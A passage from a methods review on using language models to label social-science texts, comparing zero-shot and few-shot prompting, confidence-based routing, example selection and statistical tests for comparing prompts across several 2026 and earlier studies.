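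Newer models handle extra requests better, but not perfectly. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, asked models to state their confidence from 0 to 100 along with each label. Across 48 pairings of a model and a task, this request changed accuracy by a median of 0.2 points, but in one case by 11.4. Some models also still break the answer format. Out of 7,977 texts, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 9 invalid answers and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 375, or nearly 5%. Researchers should report how many texts they lose this way, because the missing texts may differ from the rest.

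### An error that one written rule can fix

Gunes, Florczak and Yildirim (2026), in *Navigating the Prompt Space*, had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash sort the titles of US congressional bills by policy topic. The codebook puts abortion under "civil rights", but the models often labelled abortion bills "health", which is also a reasonable choice in ordinary English. The full prompt's definition of "civil rights" includes abortion rights, but only as the second-to-last item in a long list, so the researchers added a separate one-line rule assigning abortion to civil rights.

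A written rule suits this kind of error because the models make it repeatedly in the same direction, and the title usually shows when the rule applies. To find similar errors, a researcher can label a small sample, count which pairs of categories the model confuses most often, and read those texts. The researcher then needs to test the new rule on other texts, since it will do well on the ones it was based on. The rule may also create new mistakes. For example, the model could now label a hospital funding bill "civil rights" instead of "health" because it mentions abortion in passing.

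Gunes and colleagues added or removed the abortion rule and eight other notes as a group, so their scores don't isolate the rule's effect. In another of these notes, they told the models that the "culture" category covers less than 1% of titles. In a second task, on survey answers, they told the models that about 75% of the answers should be neutral. Such hints may improve accuracy, but they are a bad idea in a study meant to estimate prevalence, because the estimate in the prompt can influence the result.

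### Eighteen tasks with newer models

Ibrahim and Zaki reran 18 of the classification tasks that Ziems and colleagues had used in 2023. They kept the same 7,977 texts and the same prompts, except for the added line about confidence. In September 2026 they tested 19 language models without examples, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The table gives macro-F1, multiplied by 100, for five of the tasks. The fine-tuned model is RoBERTa-large, a much smaller language model that Ziems and colleagues trained on labelled texts for each task.

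| Task | Random guessing | Fine-tuned, 2023 | Best of the 19 | Worst of the 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stance | 33.3 | 36.1 | 75.8 | 56.1 |
| Misinformation | 50.0 | 81.6 | 83.9 | 78.7 |
| Implicit hate | 16.7 | 62.5 | 59.7 | 17.8 |
| Emotion | 16.7 | 71.6 | 61.9 | 39.3 |
| Empathy | 33.3 | 71.6 | 31.4 | 20.6 |

The choice of model barely matters for misinformation, where the best and worst models are only five points apart. On implicit hate, which has six categories, Claude Opus 5 scored 59.7 and Mistral Medium scored 17.8, about the same as guessing. One model's result on this task is therefore weak evidence of how another will perform.

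The fine-tuned model still beats the best zero-shot score on 9 of the 17 tasks for which Ziems and colleagues published a fine-tuned result. This count understates fine-tuning's performance. On three of the eight tasks it lost, including stance, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as guessing or worse, which suggests that its training failed. Without those three tasks, it wins 9 of 14. The comparison also favours zero-shot prompting because Ibrahim and Zaki picked the best of the 19 language models for each task after seeing the scores.

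All 19 language models had a lower macro-F1 than random guessing on empathy, the mental-health task on which the 2023 models also failed. Their accuracy was close to the one third expected by chance on a three-level scale, so the low macro-F1 suggests that they overused some levels and neglected others. The fine-tuned model scored 71.6, which shows that the labels follow a learnable pattern, but the prompt evidently doesn't convey the standard that the human coders applied.

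These scores would be lower for rare categories in real collections of text, because the test sets for most tasks contain roughly equal numbers of texts from each category. A model with precision and recall of 60% for one of six equally common categories has an F1 of 0.60. With the same error rates, its F1 would be 0.25 for a category as rare as "not in my backyard".

The benchmarks were also public before the models were released, so some models may have been trained on their texts and labels. If so, those models would score lower on new data.

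### Sending doubtful texts to a stronger model

If a model's confidence is informative, a researcher can keep the confident labels from a cheap model and send the remaining texts to a more expensive one. Ibrahim and Zaki tested this with Jev, a "decision model" from the company TypeSafe. Jev takes a question and a list of permitted answers, and returns one answer with a probability for each option instead of writing text. It labelled 1,000 texts for about 3 cents, compared with 86 cents for Gemini 3.8 Flash and $7.90 for Claude Fable 5.1.

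Jev is not a good replacement for the best language models. It trailed the best one on 14 of the 15 tasks in the main comparison, by a median of 11.6 points of macro-F1. But it worked well as a first step. When Ibrahim and Zaki kept Jev's labels with a confidence of at least 0.8 and sent the remaining texts to Gemini 3.8 Flash, the median accuracy was 67.4%, compared with 67.8% for Gemini alone at nearly twice the cost. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the second model, the combination cost 27% as much as Haiku alone and was slightly more accurate (63.9% against 62.2%), which is possible because the two models make different mistakes.

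High confidence didn't always mean high accuracy. On the median task, Jev gave 38% of the texts a confidence of at least 0.9, and 82% of those labels were right. Among labels with that confidence, 98% were right for figurative language but only 61% for predicting toxic conversations.

Empathy was again the worst case. Jev was at least 90% confident about 78% of the texts but was right on only 38% of those, about the same as its accuracy over all the texts, so high confidence did not make a label more likely to be right. Sending texts to a stronger model would not have helped much, because the stronger models were also inaccurate and overconfident. Expected calibration error measures the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, where 0 is ideal. Claude Opus 5 had the lowest median calibration error of the 19 language models, 0.066, but its error on empathy was 0.514.

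Researchers therefore need to check confidence on each task before using it to route texts. A small sample is enough to detect a failure as bad as this one. If 38 of 100 confident labels are right, the 95% interval for their accuracy runs from 29% to 48%. For a rare category with yes-or-no labels, researchers should check the confident positives separately, because correct labels on easy negatives can keep overall accuracy high even when many positives are wrong.

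### Why leftover categories defeat instructions

*Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (Meher, 2026) compares models on 2,000 incidents from the Global Terrorism Database, which sorts attacks into nine types. Three commercial models, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, were prompted. Three others had been fine-tuned on incidents from the database. The table includes the two most accurate of these, ConfliBERT and Confli-mBERT. The figures are F1 scores.

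| Attack type | Commercial models | ConfliBERT | Confli-mBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing or explosion | 0.87 to 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Kidnapping | 0.82 to 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Armed assault | 0.57 to 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Assassination | 0.49 to 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Unknown | 0.03 to 0.09 | 0.65 | 0.61 |

Gemini 3 Flash matched the fine-tuned models on bombings, which reports usually describe with words like "bomb" or "exploded". The commercial models did much worse on attack types that overlap. For example, when gunmen kill an official, the attack could be an armed assault or an assassination. The models almost completely failed on "unknown", even though it makes up 10.6% of the labels in the full test set, more than kidnapping.

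Meher describes the commercial models' prompt as zero-shot, but the version in the appendix contains five examples, none of an "unknown" incident. For that category, the models had only a rule telling them to use it when a description was vague or unclear. Their failure on "unknown" incidents is therefore good evidence about the rule, but the examples may have raised the scores for the other types.

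The rule doesn't specify how vague a description has to be to count as "unknown". If a report says that attackers killed two villagers but doesn't say how, a model can sensibly guess that this was an armed assault. The database's coders may have required direct evidence of the method, a standard that fine-tuned models can learn from thousands of labelled cases. Even so, the fine-tuned ConfliBERT labelled about 40% of the "unknown" incidents in the full test set as armed assaults.

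Leftover categories such as "unknown", "other" and "neutral" can also lose texts to every named category. If a model wrongly assigns 5% of the leftover texts to each of eight named categories, each error rate looks small, but the leftover category loses 40% of its texts. Telling the model to choose the best-fitting label makes this more likely, since a weak match to a named category can seem better than no match.

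Atreja and colleagues' rumour task shows the same pattern in an older model. Human coders labelled 84% of the replies as "comment", meaning that the reply did not support, deny or question the rumour. ChatGPT's overall accuracy was 62%, so it must have mislabelled at least a quarter of the comments, even if all its correct answers were comments.

Tasks that allow several labels per text, like the one in the homelessness study, often have no leftover category. In that study, a text is left unlabeled only if the model answers "no" 16 times. The same tendency to find a match then leads models to apply the named categories too often.

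### Replies to misinformation

In *Long Live Fine-Tuning*, Lee, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested whether more specific labels help. They collected 900 Reddit comments about three false or misleading claims: that one couple owns almost all of California's water, that Donald Trump told Americans to drink or inject bleach against COVID-19, and that a deported man's tattoos proved gang membership. Two people labelled each comment as belief in the claim, a correction of it, or "other".

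The models first received the same generic labels for all three topics, such as "spreads misinformation", and then six short labels specific to each topic, such as "outrage" and "endorse" for the water claim. The researchers converted these six labels back into the three categories. The table shows macro-F1 with generic labels, then with specific ones. BART-MNLI is an older, smaller model that estimates whether a text implies each label.

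| Model | Environment | Health | Immigration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART-MNLI | 0.31 → 0.54 | 0.28 → 0.34 | 0.27 → 0.27 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.54 → 0.58 | 0.48 → 0.40 | 0.48 → 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.45 → 0.59 | 0.53 → 0.43 | 0.43 → 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.38 → 0.65 | 0.46 → 0.52 | 0.41 → 0.54 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

For BART-MNLI, the specific labels clearly helped only with the environment claim. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also improved significantly on immigration. On health, Haiku and Gemini did worse with the specific labels, likely because the coders' definition of belief in the bleach claim included ridicule and political humour about Trump, and neither "spreads misinformation" nor "insistence", the specific label for belief, obviously describes a joke.

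With generic labels, Sonnet had an F1 of only 0.17 for belief. A simple explanation is that the prompt included neither the false claim nor the coders' definitions, so a model had to decide whether a comment spread misinformation without knowing which claim was in question. Lee and colleagues give a more complicated explanation, that safety training makes the model reluctant to accuse a commenter of spreading misinformation, but Sonnet refused to label only 5 of 900 comments.

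The specific labels raised Sonnet's average macro-F1 over the three topics from 0.42 to 0.57, close to the fine-tuned RoBERTa's 0.62. Sonnet's average F1 for belief rose to 0.55, slightly above RoBERTa's 0.52. Lee and colleagues' conclusion that fine-tuning has its greatest advantage on belief holds for the generic labels, but that advantage largely disappears for Sonnet with the specific ones.

"Other" did not benefit in the same way, even though the specific labels divided it into named parts such as "off-topic". Haiku's F1 for "other" fell from 0.56 with generic labels to between 0.23 and 0.37 with specific ones, while Sonnet's hardly changed. The two human coders also found this category difficult, and about 78% of their disagreements involved it.

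### When to fine-tune instead

Fine-tuning is often cheap once the labels exist. Meher trained Confli-mBERT in about four hours on one rented processor for $5 to $15. The model then labelled 37,709 incidents on a laptop in five and a half minutes. Using a saved model also avoids the risk that a company will change or withdraw a commercial one during a study.

Labelling the training data is the main expense. Meher had 170,623 labelled incidents for training. Lee and colleagues used only about 240 comments per topic, but their results were unstable for belief, the hardest category, where RoBERTa's F1 had a standard deviation of 0.12 across five splits of the data into training and test sets.

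Fine-tuning is most likely to run short of labels in rare categories. Confli-mBERT trained on 613 hijackings but had an F1 of only 0.37 for hijacking on the full test set. ConfliBERT, which had also trained on a large collection of texts about conflict, scored 0.70. In the smaller sample, Gemini 3 Flash had the best F1 for hijacking, 0.77, based on only about eight cases.

The homelessness corpus has the same problem with "not in my backyard" and "racist". After setting some positive texts aside for testing, a researcher would have too few left to fine-tune a useful classifier for either category, but enough for a few-shot prompt.

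## Choosing examples: what they teach a model and what they cannot

Which labelled texts a researcher should put in a few-shot prompt depends on what a model can learn from an example.

### What an example can show

Suppose a prompt includes the invented post "Nobody on our street heard about the shelter until the trucks came", followed by the line "Categories: not in my backyard". The model can learn several things from it:

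- The format of the answer, which is a category name on one line with no explanation.
- The set of labels, since the name matches one in the instructions.
- The kind of text to expect, here a short, informal complaint about a local matter.
- How often a label occurs. If three of five examples carry this label, the category may appear to be common.
- Where the category's boundary lies. The writer complains about the lack of notice and never actually rejects the shelter, so the label shows that such complaints count.

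Only the last of these depends on the example having the correct label. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested how much that matters by replacing the labels in the examples with random ones from the same set. The study used 26 datasets, including hate speech detection, and six language models with up to 175 billion parameters, with 16 examples in each prompt. Random labels lowered scores by only 0 to 5 percentage points, and by 2.6 points on average in classification tasks. For most models, examples with random labels were still clearly better than no examples.

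Min and colleagues then kept the random labels and changed other parts of the examples. Replacing the texts with sentences from an unrelated source lowered performance by a further 3 to 16 points in three of the four set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself. Examples with only texts or only labels helped little or not at all.

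These results suggest that the models used the examples mostly to recognise a task they could already do. But random labels are a mild test, because in a two-way task half of them are right by chance. When every label was wrong, one model, GPT-J, lost nearly 10 points on classification. There were also exceptions to the averages, such as a loss of nearly 14 points for GPT-J on the sentiment of financial news. Min and colleagues warn that examples may not work at all if a model didn't learn the link between texts and labels in training. This is a serious concern for categories that a codebook defines in an unusual way.

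### Why five examples may barely move a strong prior

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, offer a theory of how a model can pick up a task from examples. While learning to predict text, a model has to infer what kind of document it is reading. Given the prompt "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was", it infers that the pattern is a name followed by a nationality, and continues with "Polish". Xie and colleagues call such a hidden pattern a concept and write the prediction as

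p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

The model's answer is an average of the answers it would give under each possible concept, weighted by each concept's probability given the prompt. By Bayes' rule, that probability is proportional to the concept's prior probability times the probability of the prompt under that concept.

An invented case with two concepts shows how this affects labelling. The everyday reading of "not in my backyard" covers only outright refusals of a shelter, while the codebook's reading also covers reluctant acceptance. Suppose the model initially gives the everyday reading a 99% probability and the codebook's 1%. A post expressing reluctant acceptance has a 10% chance of getting the label under the everyday reading and a 90% chance under the codebook's. An outright refusal is equally likely to get the label under both.

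Of the five positive examples in the prompt, four are outright refusals and one is a reluctant post. The refusals fit both readings equally well, so each multiplies the odds by 1. The reluctant post multiplies them by 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. The odds in favour of the codebook's reading are then (0.01 / 0.99) × 9 = 0.091, which is a probability of 8.3%. For a new reluctant post, the probability of the label is 0.083 × 0.9 + 0.917 × 0.1, or about 17%, so the model will usually leave the label out.

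| Reluctant posts among the five examples | Probability of the codebook's reading | Probability of labelling a new reluctant post |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 11% |
| 1 | 8% | 17% |
| 2 | 45% | 46% |
| 3 | 88% | 80% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 90% |

The number of examples matters less than how many of them are cases where the model's reading of the category differs from the intended one. Clear cases are the easiest to find, and coders agree on them most, but they do not correct the model's reading.

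Real models don't follow the calculation exactly. Xie and colleagues proved their result for idealised text from a simple statistical process, assuming the task was among the concepts in the training data. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes later work that relaxes some of their assumptions. Xie and colleagues also trained small models on artificial text built from five concepts. These models couldn't use examples to learn any other concept. In some settings, they were less accurate with a few examples than with none, although accuracy could recover with more examples. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 points, whereas the calculation above gives the same answer in any order.

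### Larger models and reversed labels

Later work showed that some models do learn from the labels. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Jerry Wei and colleagues reversed the labels in the examples, so that positive film reviews were marked "negative" and negative ones "positive". They scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the examples perfectly would score close to 0%. With 16 examples per category, reversing the labels cut the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 from 90.3% to 22.5%, averaged over six tasks that included hate speech detection. Small models mostly kept giving their usual answers.

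Wei and colleagues also found that instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, made models less likely to override their priors. When all the labels in the examples were reversed, Google's PaLM followed them often enough that its accuracy fell as low as 31%, but no instruction-tuned version fell below the 50% expected from guessing. This matters for social scientists because nearly all the models they use have had such training. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that further training on tasks with arbitrary symbols as labels restored the ability to follow reversed labels, but only on some datasets.

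*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that when small models were shown examples with reversed labels, their answers matched those labels about 52% of the time on two sentiment tasks. This is close to guessing, so the examples disrupted the models' usual answers without teaching them new ones. The paper's "semantic override rate" of exactly zero is not evidence that the models failed to learn the reversed labels, because it counts only answers that match both the true label and the reversed one, and the two always differ.

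### Contested categories

Reversed labels are an unusually clear signal because every example contradicts the model's prior in the same way. A codebook usually differs from everyday usage on only some texts, and coders may disagree about which ones.

In *The Strong Pull of Prior Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Chochlakis, Potamianos and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in emotion labeling, using 886 tweets and 800 Reddit comments that could each express several emotions or none. To estimate a model's prior, they used Min and colleagues' method of giving it examples with randomly drawn labels. They then gave the model 5, 15 or 25 correctly labeled examples and compared its answers with the human labels and with its own answers under random labels. If the answers were closer to those it gave with random labels, they called the difference the pull of the prior.

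One of their similarity measures is the Jaccard score, the number of labels that two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. Suppose humans label a tweet "anger" and "sadness", and the model answers "anger" and "disgust" whether the examples in its prompt have correct or random labels. Its answer with correctly labeled examples scores 1/3 against the human labels and 1 against its answer with randomly labeled ones. The prior's pull on this tweet is the difference, 0.67.

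Most models showed a positive pull, which was stronger in larger models. GPT-3.5 did no better with correct labels than with random ones. Adding examples didn't generally weaken the pull. A much smaller model trained on the labelled data outperformed all the language models, by more than 50% on the Reddit comments.

The measure probably exaggerates the pull of the model's priors. Errors in the human labels make the model's answers look less like them, while two sets of answers from the same model share its tendencies. Correct labels did not improve GPT-3.5's performance, which is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on this comparison. The result also seems to conflict with Wei and colleagues' finding that larger models override their priors more easily. A likely explanation is that the larger models could follow a simple reversal but couldn't find a consistent rule in the emotion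 labels.

In *Larger Language Models Don't Care How You Think* (Chochlakis, Pandiyan and colleagues, 2024), experts wrote out the reasoning behind each example's label, for emotions and for moral themes such as care and loyalty. Of the six models tested, this clearly helped only smaller ones. On the moral themes, GPT-4o mini did best with five examples without reasoning, and its scores fell as the researchers added more examples.

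Majority voting may be part of why models can't find a rule. Three coders labelling "solutions" might each use a different rule. The first tags any post that names a service, the second any post that gives a cost, and the third any post that gives a date. "The shelter opens on Monday" gets two votes, as does "The shelter will cost $2 million", but "We need the shelter" gets only one. Each coder is consistent, yet the majority labels follow a rule that none of them uses and that a model would struggle to infer from a handful of posts. If different coders label different posts, there may be no stable rule.

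In the Bayesian example, inconsistent labels also cancel each other out. Each reluctant post labelled "not in my backyard" multiplies the odds of the codebook's reading by 9, and each one without the label divides them by 9. After three reluctant posts with the label and two without, the probability of the codebook's reading is therefore 8.3%, the same as after a single post with the label.

*Aggregation Artifacts in Subjective Tasks Collapse Large Language Models' Posteriors* (Chochlakis, Potamianos and colleagues, 2024) tests this explanation. The researchers prompted six models with the same 45 texts, labelled either by one coder or by majority vote, and scored each model against labels from the same source. Models usually matched the majority labels less well than they matched most individual coders, and on average the majority labels ranked at the 22nd percentile.

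One coder had a simple habit of tagging "authority" whenever a post mentioned an authority figure. When the examples carried this coder's own labels instead of random ones, F1 for the coder's "authority" labels rose from 0.19 to 0.30, averaged over the six models, with and without written reasoning. The researchers contrast this with "equality", where they saw no such habit, but its F1 also rose, from 0.21 to 0.27, so the models seem to have learned the habit only in part. The test sets had about 100 texts or fewer, and the evidence is correlational. The researchers conclude that majority voting explains only part of the gap between prompted models and trained ones.

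The same three people coded every text in the homelessness corpus, so changes of coder can't have made its labels inconsistent. But they split on more than half of the texts for "solutions", and those labels may still be inconsistent because different pairs of coders could have decided different texts. Using only examples with unanimous labels, as Karr and colleagues did, avoids much of this inconsistency, but it also tends to remove the borderline texts from which a model could learn where the category's boundary lies.

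### Rare categories and label frequency

A small set of examples can't both match a rare category's true frequency and show the model what that category looks like. If 2.5% of texts oppose a shelter, five randomly chosen examples have a 12% chance of including at least one that does. A researcher would need 40 examples to include one on average, and about 340 for a category as rare as "racist". If the researcher deliberately makes one of the five examples positive, the category appears in 20% of the examples, eight times its true share.

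Early evidence suggested that the balance and order of examples in a prompt could badly distort a model's answers. In *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021), researchers gave a version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion parameters four film reviews as examples. The model favoured labels that were more common in the prompt or appeared near its end. After three positive reviews followed by one negative, it labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative. In one case, reordering the same four examples changed accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%.

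Zhao and colleagues corrected for this by asking the model to label a meaningless text, such as "N/A". With one prompt, the model gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive. They then divided each label's probability for a real text by its probability for "N/A". A review with a 60% probability of being positive scores 60 / 61.8 = 0.97 for positive and 40 / 38.2 = 1.05 for negative, so the corrected answer is negative. The method assumes that a meaningless text should be equally likely to get either label. This makes little sense for a category that applies to 2.5% of texts, and the correction could make the model apply that label too often.

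Newer and larger models are less sensitive to label frequency. *Beyond Performance* (Reif and Schwartz, 2024) varied the balance of labels among eight examples in 197 two-way tasks, using models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The balance had little effect unless one label appeared only once or not at all. The paper also found that the "N/A" correction made bias worse in instruction-tuned models.

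When a category is rare, randomly chosen examples almost always have the extreme imbalance that does cause problems. If 2.5% of texts are positive, 98% of random sets of eight will contain one positive or none. Including two positives would avoid this, but the category would then appear ten times as often in the examples as in the texts. Reif and Schwartz's results suggest that a model would tolerate this, but they measured differences in accuracy between labels, not the prevalence gap. Even a slight tendency to over-tag could nearly double the estimated prevalence of a category this rare.

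Matching the natural frequencies doesn't guarantee good results either. Ovcharov (2026), in *Tokenizer Fertility and Zero-Shot Performance of Foundation Models on Ukrainian Legal Text*, had models classify the outcomes of 273 court rulings, 84% of which granted the request. The two models that examples had harmed most were tested again with examples in roughly natural proportions:

| Model | No examples | One example per outcome | Four "granted", one "denied" |
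|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Super 3 | 96.0% | 83.2% | 80.2% |
| Qwen3 235B | 93.8% | 67.8% | 67.4% |

Ovcharov concludes that label frequency was not the main cause of the losses and blames the complex word forms of Ukrainian. It is plausible that label frequency was not the main cause, but the study can't show that Ukrainian word forms were, since it didn't run the same test in another language. The natural-proportion prompt also included examples of only two of the four outcomes, which could have caused other problems. The exact size of the loss is uncertain because the paper elsewhere gives Qwen's accuracy as 49.1% with what appears to be the original few-shot prompt.

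### Is it the examples or the longer prompt?

Adding examples also makes a prompt much longer, and the extra length could affect a model's answers. Ovcharov's *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026) tries to separate the effect of length from that of the examples' content in 12 open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The models sorted Ukrainian news by topic and predicted the outcomes of court cases. Two gave unusable answers, which left ten.

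The study measures how much examples shift a model's hidden state, the list of numbers that represents the prompt inside the model just before it answers. It compares this state with and without examples, then repeats the comparison with random text of the same length in place of the examples. Subtracting the second shift from the first leaves the part due to the content of the examples.

The part of the hidden-state shift that came from the examples' content predicted whether examples helped a model on the news task (rank correlation 0.65, p = 0.043), but the total shift did not (correlation 0.20). Across the ten models, random text alone produced a median of 22% of the shift, so in most of them the content of the examples changed the hidden state more than the length did. Llama 3.3 70B, whose accuracy fell slightly with examples, was an exception, with random text producing 79% of the shift.

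With only ten models, the correlation is fragile, and it drops to 0.50 without the model that had the largest content shift. The one causal test is also weak. Ovcharov blocked Llama's final step from drawing on the examples, and the model's accuracy on the news task rose from 55.9% (114 of 204 texts) to 59.3% (121), compared with 58.3% (119) for a prompt without examples. The model also ran in a compressed form, which may have affected how it handled examples.

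The study doesn't report how accurate the models were with random text in place of the examples, so it can't show how much a longer prompt by itself reduces accuracy. A researcher could test this by replacing the examples with irrelevant text of the same length and scoring the labels as usual.

### Putting a set together

For the shelter category, a small set of invented examples might look like this:

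```
Post: "The Elm Street shelter is two years late and over budget."
Categories: none

Post: "I voted for the shelter money, but this corner is the wrong
place for it."
Categories: not in my backyard

Post: "The county bought a motel to house 60 people."
Categories: solutions

Post: "No shelter on Elm Street. Put it somewhere else."
Categories: not in my backyard
```

About eight examples is a sensible starting point. Min and colleagues found little improvement beyond eight, and Reif and Schwartz found that differences in accuracy between labels stopped shrinking at about the same number. More may help if each example closely resembles the text to be labelled. With such examples, GPT-3.5 kept improving at labelling emotions up to 55 examples, while Llama 2 13B stopped improving at 25. A codebook with many categories may also need more than eight examples to cover them all, although one text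 can illustrate several categories.

To find similar examples, researchers use a program that turns each text into a list of numbers and picks the labelled texts whose numbers are closest to the new text's. Chochlakis and colleagues used this method to get the best performance from their models, which still trailed the smaller trained model. The method needs a larger pool of labelled texts, which must exclude the texts used for testing. It also gives every text a different prompt, so posts from a city with many shelter disputes would come with more positive examples than posts from elsewhere. This could exaggerate the difference between cities. A fixed set of examples is safer for comparing groups, unless the researcher checks the prevalence gap in each group.

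None of these studies directly compares borderline examples with clear ones, so the case for borderline examples rests on the Bayesian argument. Borderline examples make most sense where a written rule settles the label, as with the post about "this corner". If coders still disagree after applying the rule, the example's label is partly arbitrary and may teach the model the wrong boundary. Chochlakis and colleagues suggest that leaving out ambiguous texts might improve results, but they didn't test this.

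Negative examples are most useful when they look like positives. The post about the late shelter criticizes a shelter but doesn't oppose its location, so it could discourage a model from tagging every complaint. In the Bayesian calculation, such a text is as informative as a borderline positive if the two readings differ on it by the same amount. An example labelled "none" also shows the model that it can leave a text without a category. The evidence here is also indirect, so a researcher should compare precision and recall with and without the negative examples.

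The extreme order effects come from an old, small model, but they are easy to check for. A researcher can label a few hundred texts with the same examples in several random orders and see how much each category's share of the texts changes. If it changes a lot, the researcher can combine the answers from several orders by majority vote.

Reif and Schwartz tried five random sets of eight examples on each task with Llama 2 7B. The average F1 was 0.36 for the worst set on each task, 0.48 for the median and 0.57 for the best. A researcher who tries five sets on the test texts and reports only the best, which scored about 9 points higher than the median here, could therefore overstate performance. To avoid this, the researcher needs separate labelled texts for choosing the set.

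A researcher can shuffle the labels among the examples and run the prompt again. If a category's results stay the same, the model isn't learning anything about that category from the correct labels, and any benefit from the examples comes from their format or the kind of text they contain. A clearer definition or a fine-tuned model is then more likely to help than more examples of the same kind.

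## Comparing the two prompts fairly, and what the comparisons found

To find out whether examples help, a researcher can run both prompts on the same human-labelled texts and compare the scores. The comparison is fair only if nothing differs except the examples. A few-shot prompt can also score higher because the researcher tried more versions of it, or because a script could parse more of its answers.

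### Designing the test

In *Magic Words or Methodical Work?*, McLaren, Cross and colleagues (2026) recommend splitting the human-labelled texts into three sets: one to take examples from, one for comparing prompts, and one for scoring the chosen prompt once. The third set is needed because choosing and scoring a prompt on the same texts overstates its performance. Researchers who give the model the human coders' exact codebook and never revise it don't need the second set.

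The model version, the temperature, the number of texts per request and the wording of the instructions should also stay the same. If only the few-shot prompt includes an instruction to answer in one word, the researcher can't tell whether the examples or that instruction caused a difference in the results.

Because both prompts label the same texts, the test should compare them text by text. Here is an invented result for 500 texts:

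| | Few-shot right | Few-shot wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot right | 380 | 25 |
| Zero-shot wrong | 45 | 50 |

Accuracy is 81% for zero-shot prompting and 85% for few-shot. McNemar's test uses only the 70 texts on which exactly one prompt was right. If the prompts were equally good, each would be right on about 35 of them. Few-shot was right on 45 and zero-shot on 25, which gives χ² = (45 − 25)² / (45 + 25) = 5.7 and a p-value of about 0.02. A test that treated the two scores as if they came from different texts would give p = 0.09 and not detect the difference.

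F1 isn't an average over texts, so McNemar's test doesn't work for it, but a permutation test does. For each text, the computer chooses at random, with equal odds, whether to swap the two prompts' labels. It then recalculates the difference in F1 over all the texts. After thousands of repetitions, p is the share of recalculated differences at least as large as the original one.

A paired test needs roughly 7.84 × d / δ² texts to detect an accuracy difference of δ four times out of five, where d is the share of texts on which exactly one prompt is right. Detecting a difference of 4 percentage points takes about 490 texts if d is 10% and 980 if d is 20%. With 200 texts and a d of 10%, the smallest difference the test can detect that often is about 6 points.

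Rare categories are much harder to compare. Even if a few-shot prompt found all five "racist" texts in the homelessness corpus and a zero-shot prompt found none, an exact test would give p = 2 × 0.5⁵, or 0.06, which is above the usual 5% threshold. Testing all 16 categories separately at that threshold also gives a 56% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the tests are independent.

### Unreadable answers

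Suppose 80% of a model's readable answers are correct, with or without examples in the prompt. Without examples, 5% of its answers are unreadable, and with examples, 1% are. If unreadable answers count as errors, adding examples raises accuracy from 76% to 79%, although the model is no better at telling the categories apart. A stricter instruction about the format might have produced the same gain. In tasks with several labels, a script may turn an unreadable answer into "no" for every category, which looks like under-tagging.

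Dwivedi and Soni (2026) ran into this problem in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, where they had five models sort 200 news articles into four topics. The table shows macro-F1 by number of examples after they fixed their parser, the script that turns a model's answer into a label.

| Model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
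| GPT-4o mini | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

With the original parser, Llama 3.3 70B's score fell from 0.80 with no examples to 0.26 with five, and the parser could not read 76% of the five-example answers. The repaired parser could not read only 2% of them, and with it the score fell from 0.91 to 0.79. Most of the apparent harm from examples was therefore a measurement error.

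But the published code doesn't fully explain the repair. Both parsers, as printed, search for a topic name anywhere in the answer, so the original should have found the label in the answer that Dwivedi and Soni give as a typical failure, a long sentence ending in "World". Their limit of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) would also have cut that sentence off before it reached the label. The exact figures for this model, including the loss that remains after the repair, are therefore uncertain.

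Llama 3.1 8B shows the opposite effect. Dwivedi and Soni attribute its low score without examples to answers that didn't give one definite label, and one example fixed this. The small gains for Gemini and GPT-4o mini were not statistically significant. Dwivedi and Soni estimate that detecting a gain of 0.04 would take about 700 articles.

A label from outside the allowed list can distort macro-F1 even when nearly all the answers are readable. In Gunes and colleagues' study of congressional bill titles, one pair of prompts listed only the topic names and had GPT-4o label ten titles at a time. Adding examples lowered the reported macro-F1 from 0.646 to 0.620, yet accuracy rose slightly, from 71.0% to 71.2%. The published scores for the 22 classes (21 topics plus private bills) average 0.646 without examples and 0.648 with them, so the apparent harm disappears when both averages use the same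 classes. The 0.620 figure results only from dividing the total by 23. GPT-4o probably returned at least one label that wasn't on the list, which common scoring software counts as an extra class with an F1 of zero.

To guard against these errors, researchers can fix the list of classes before scoring. They can also report the share of unreadable answers and compare the prompts only on texts for which both produced a readable answer.

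### Asking again and asking differently

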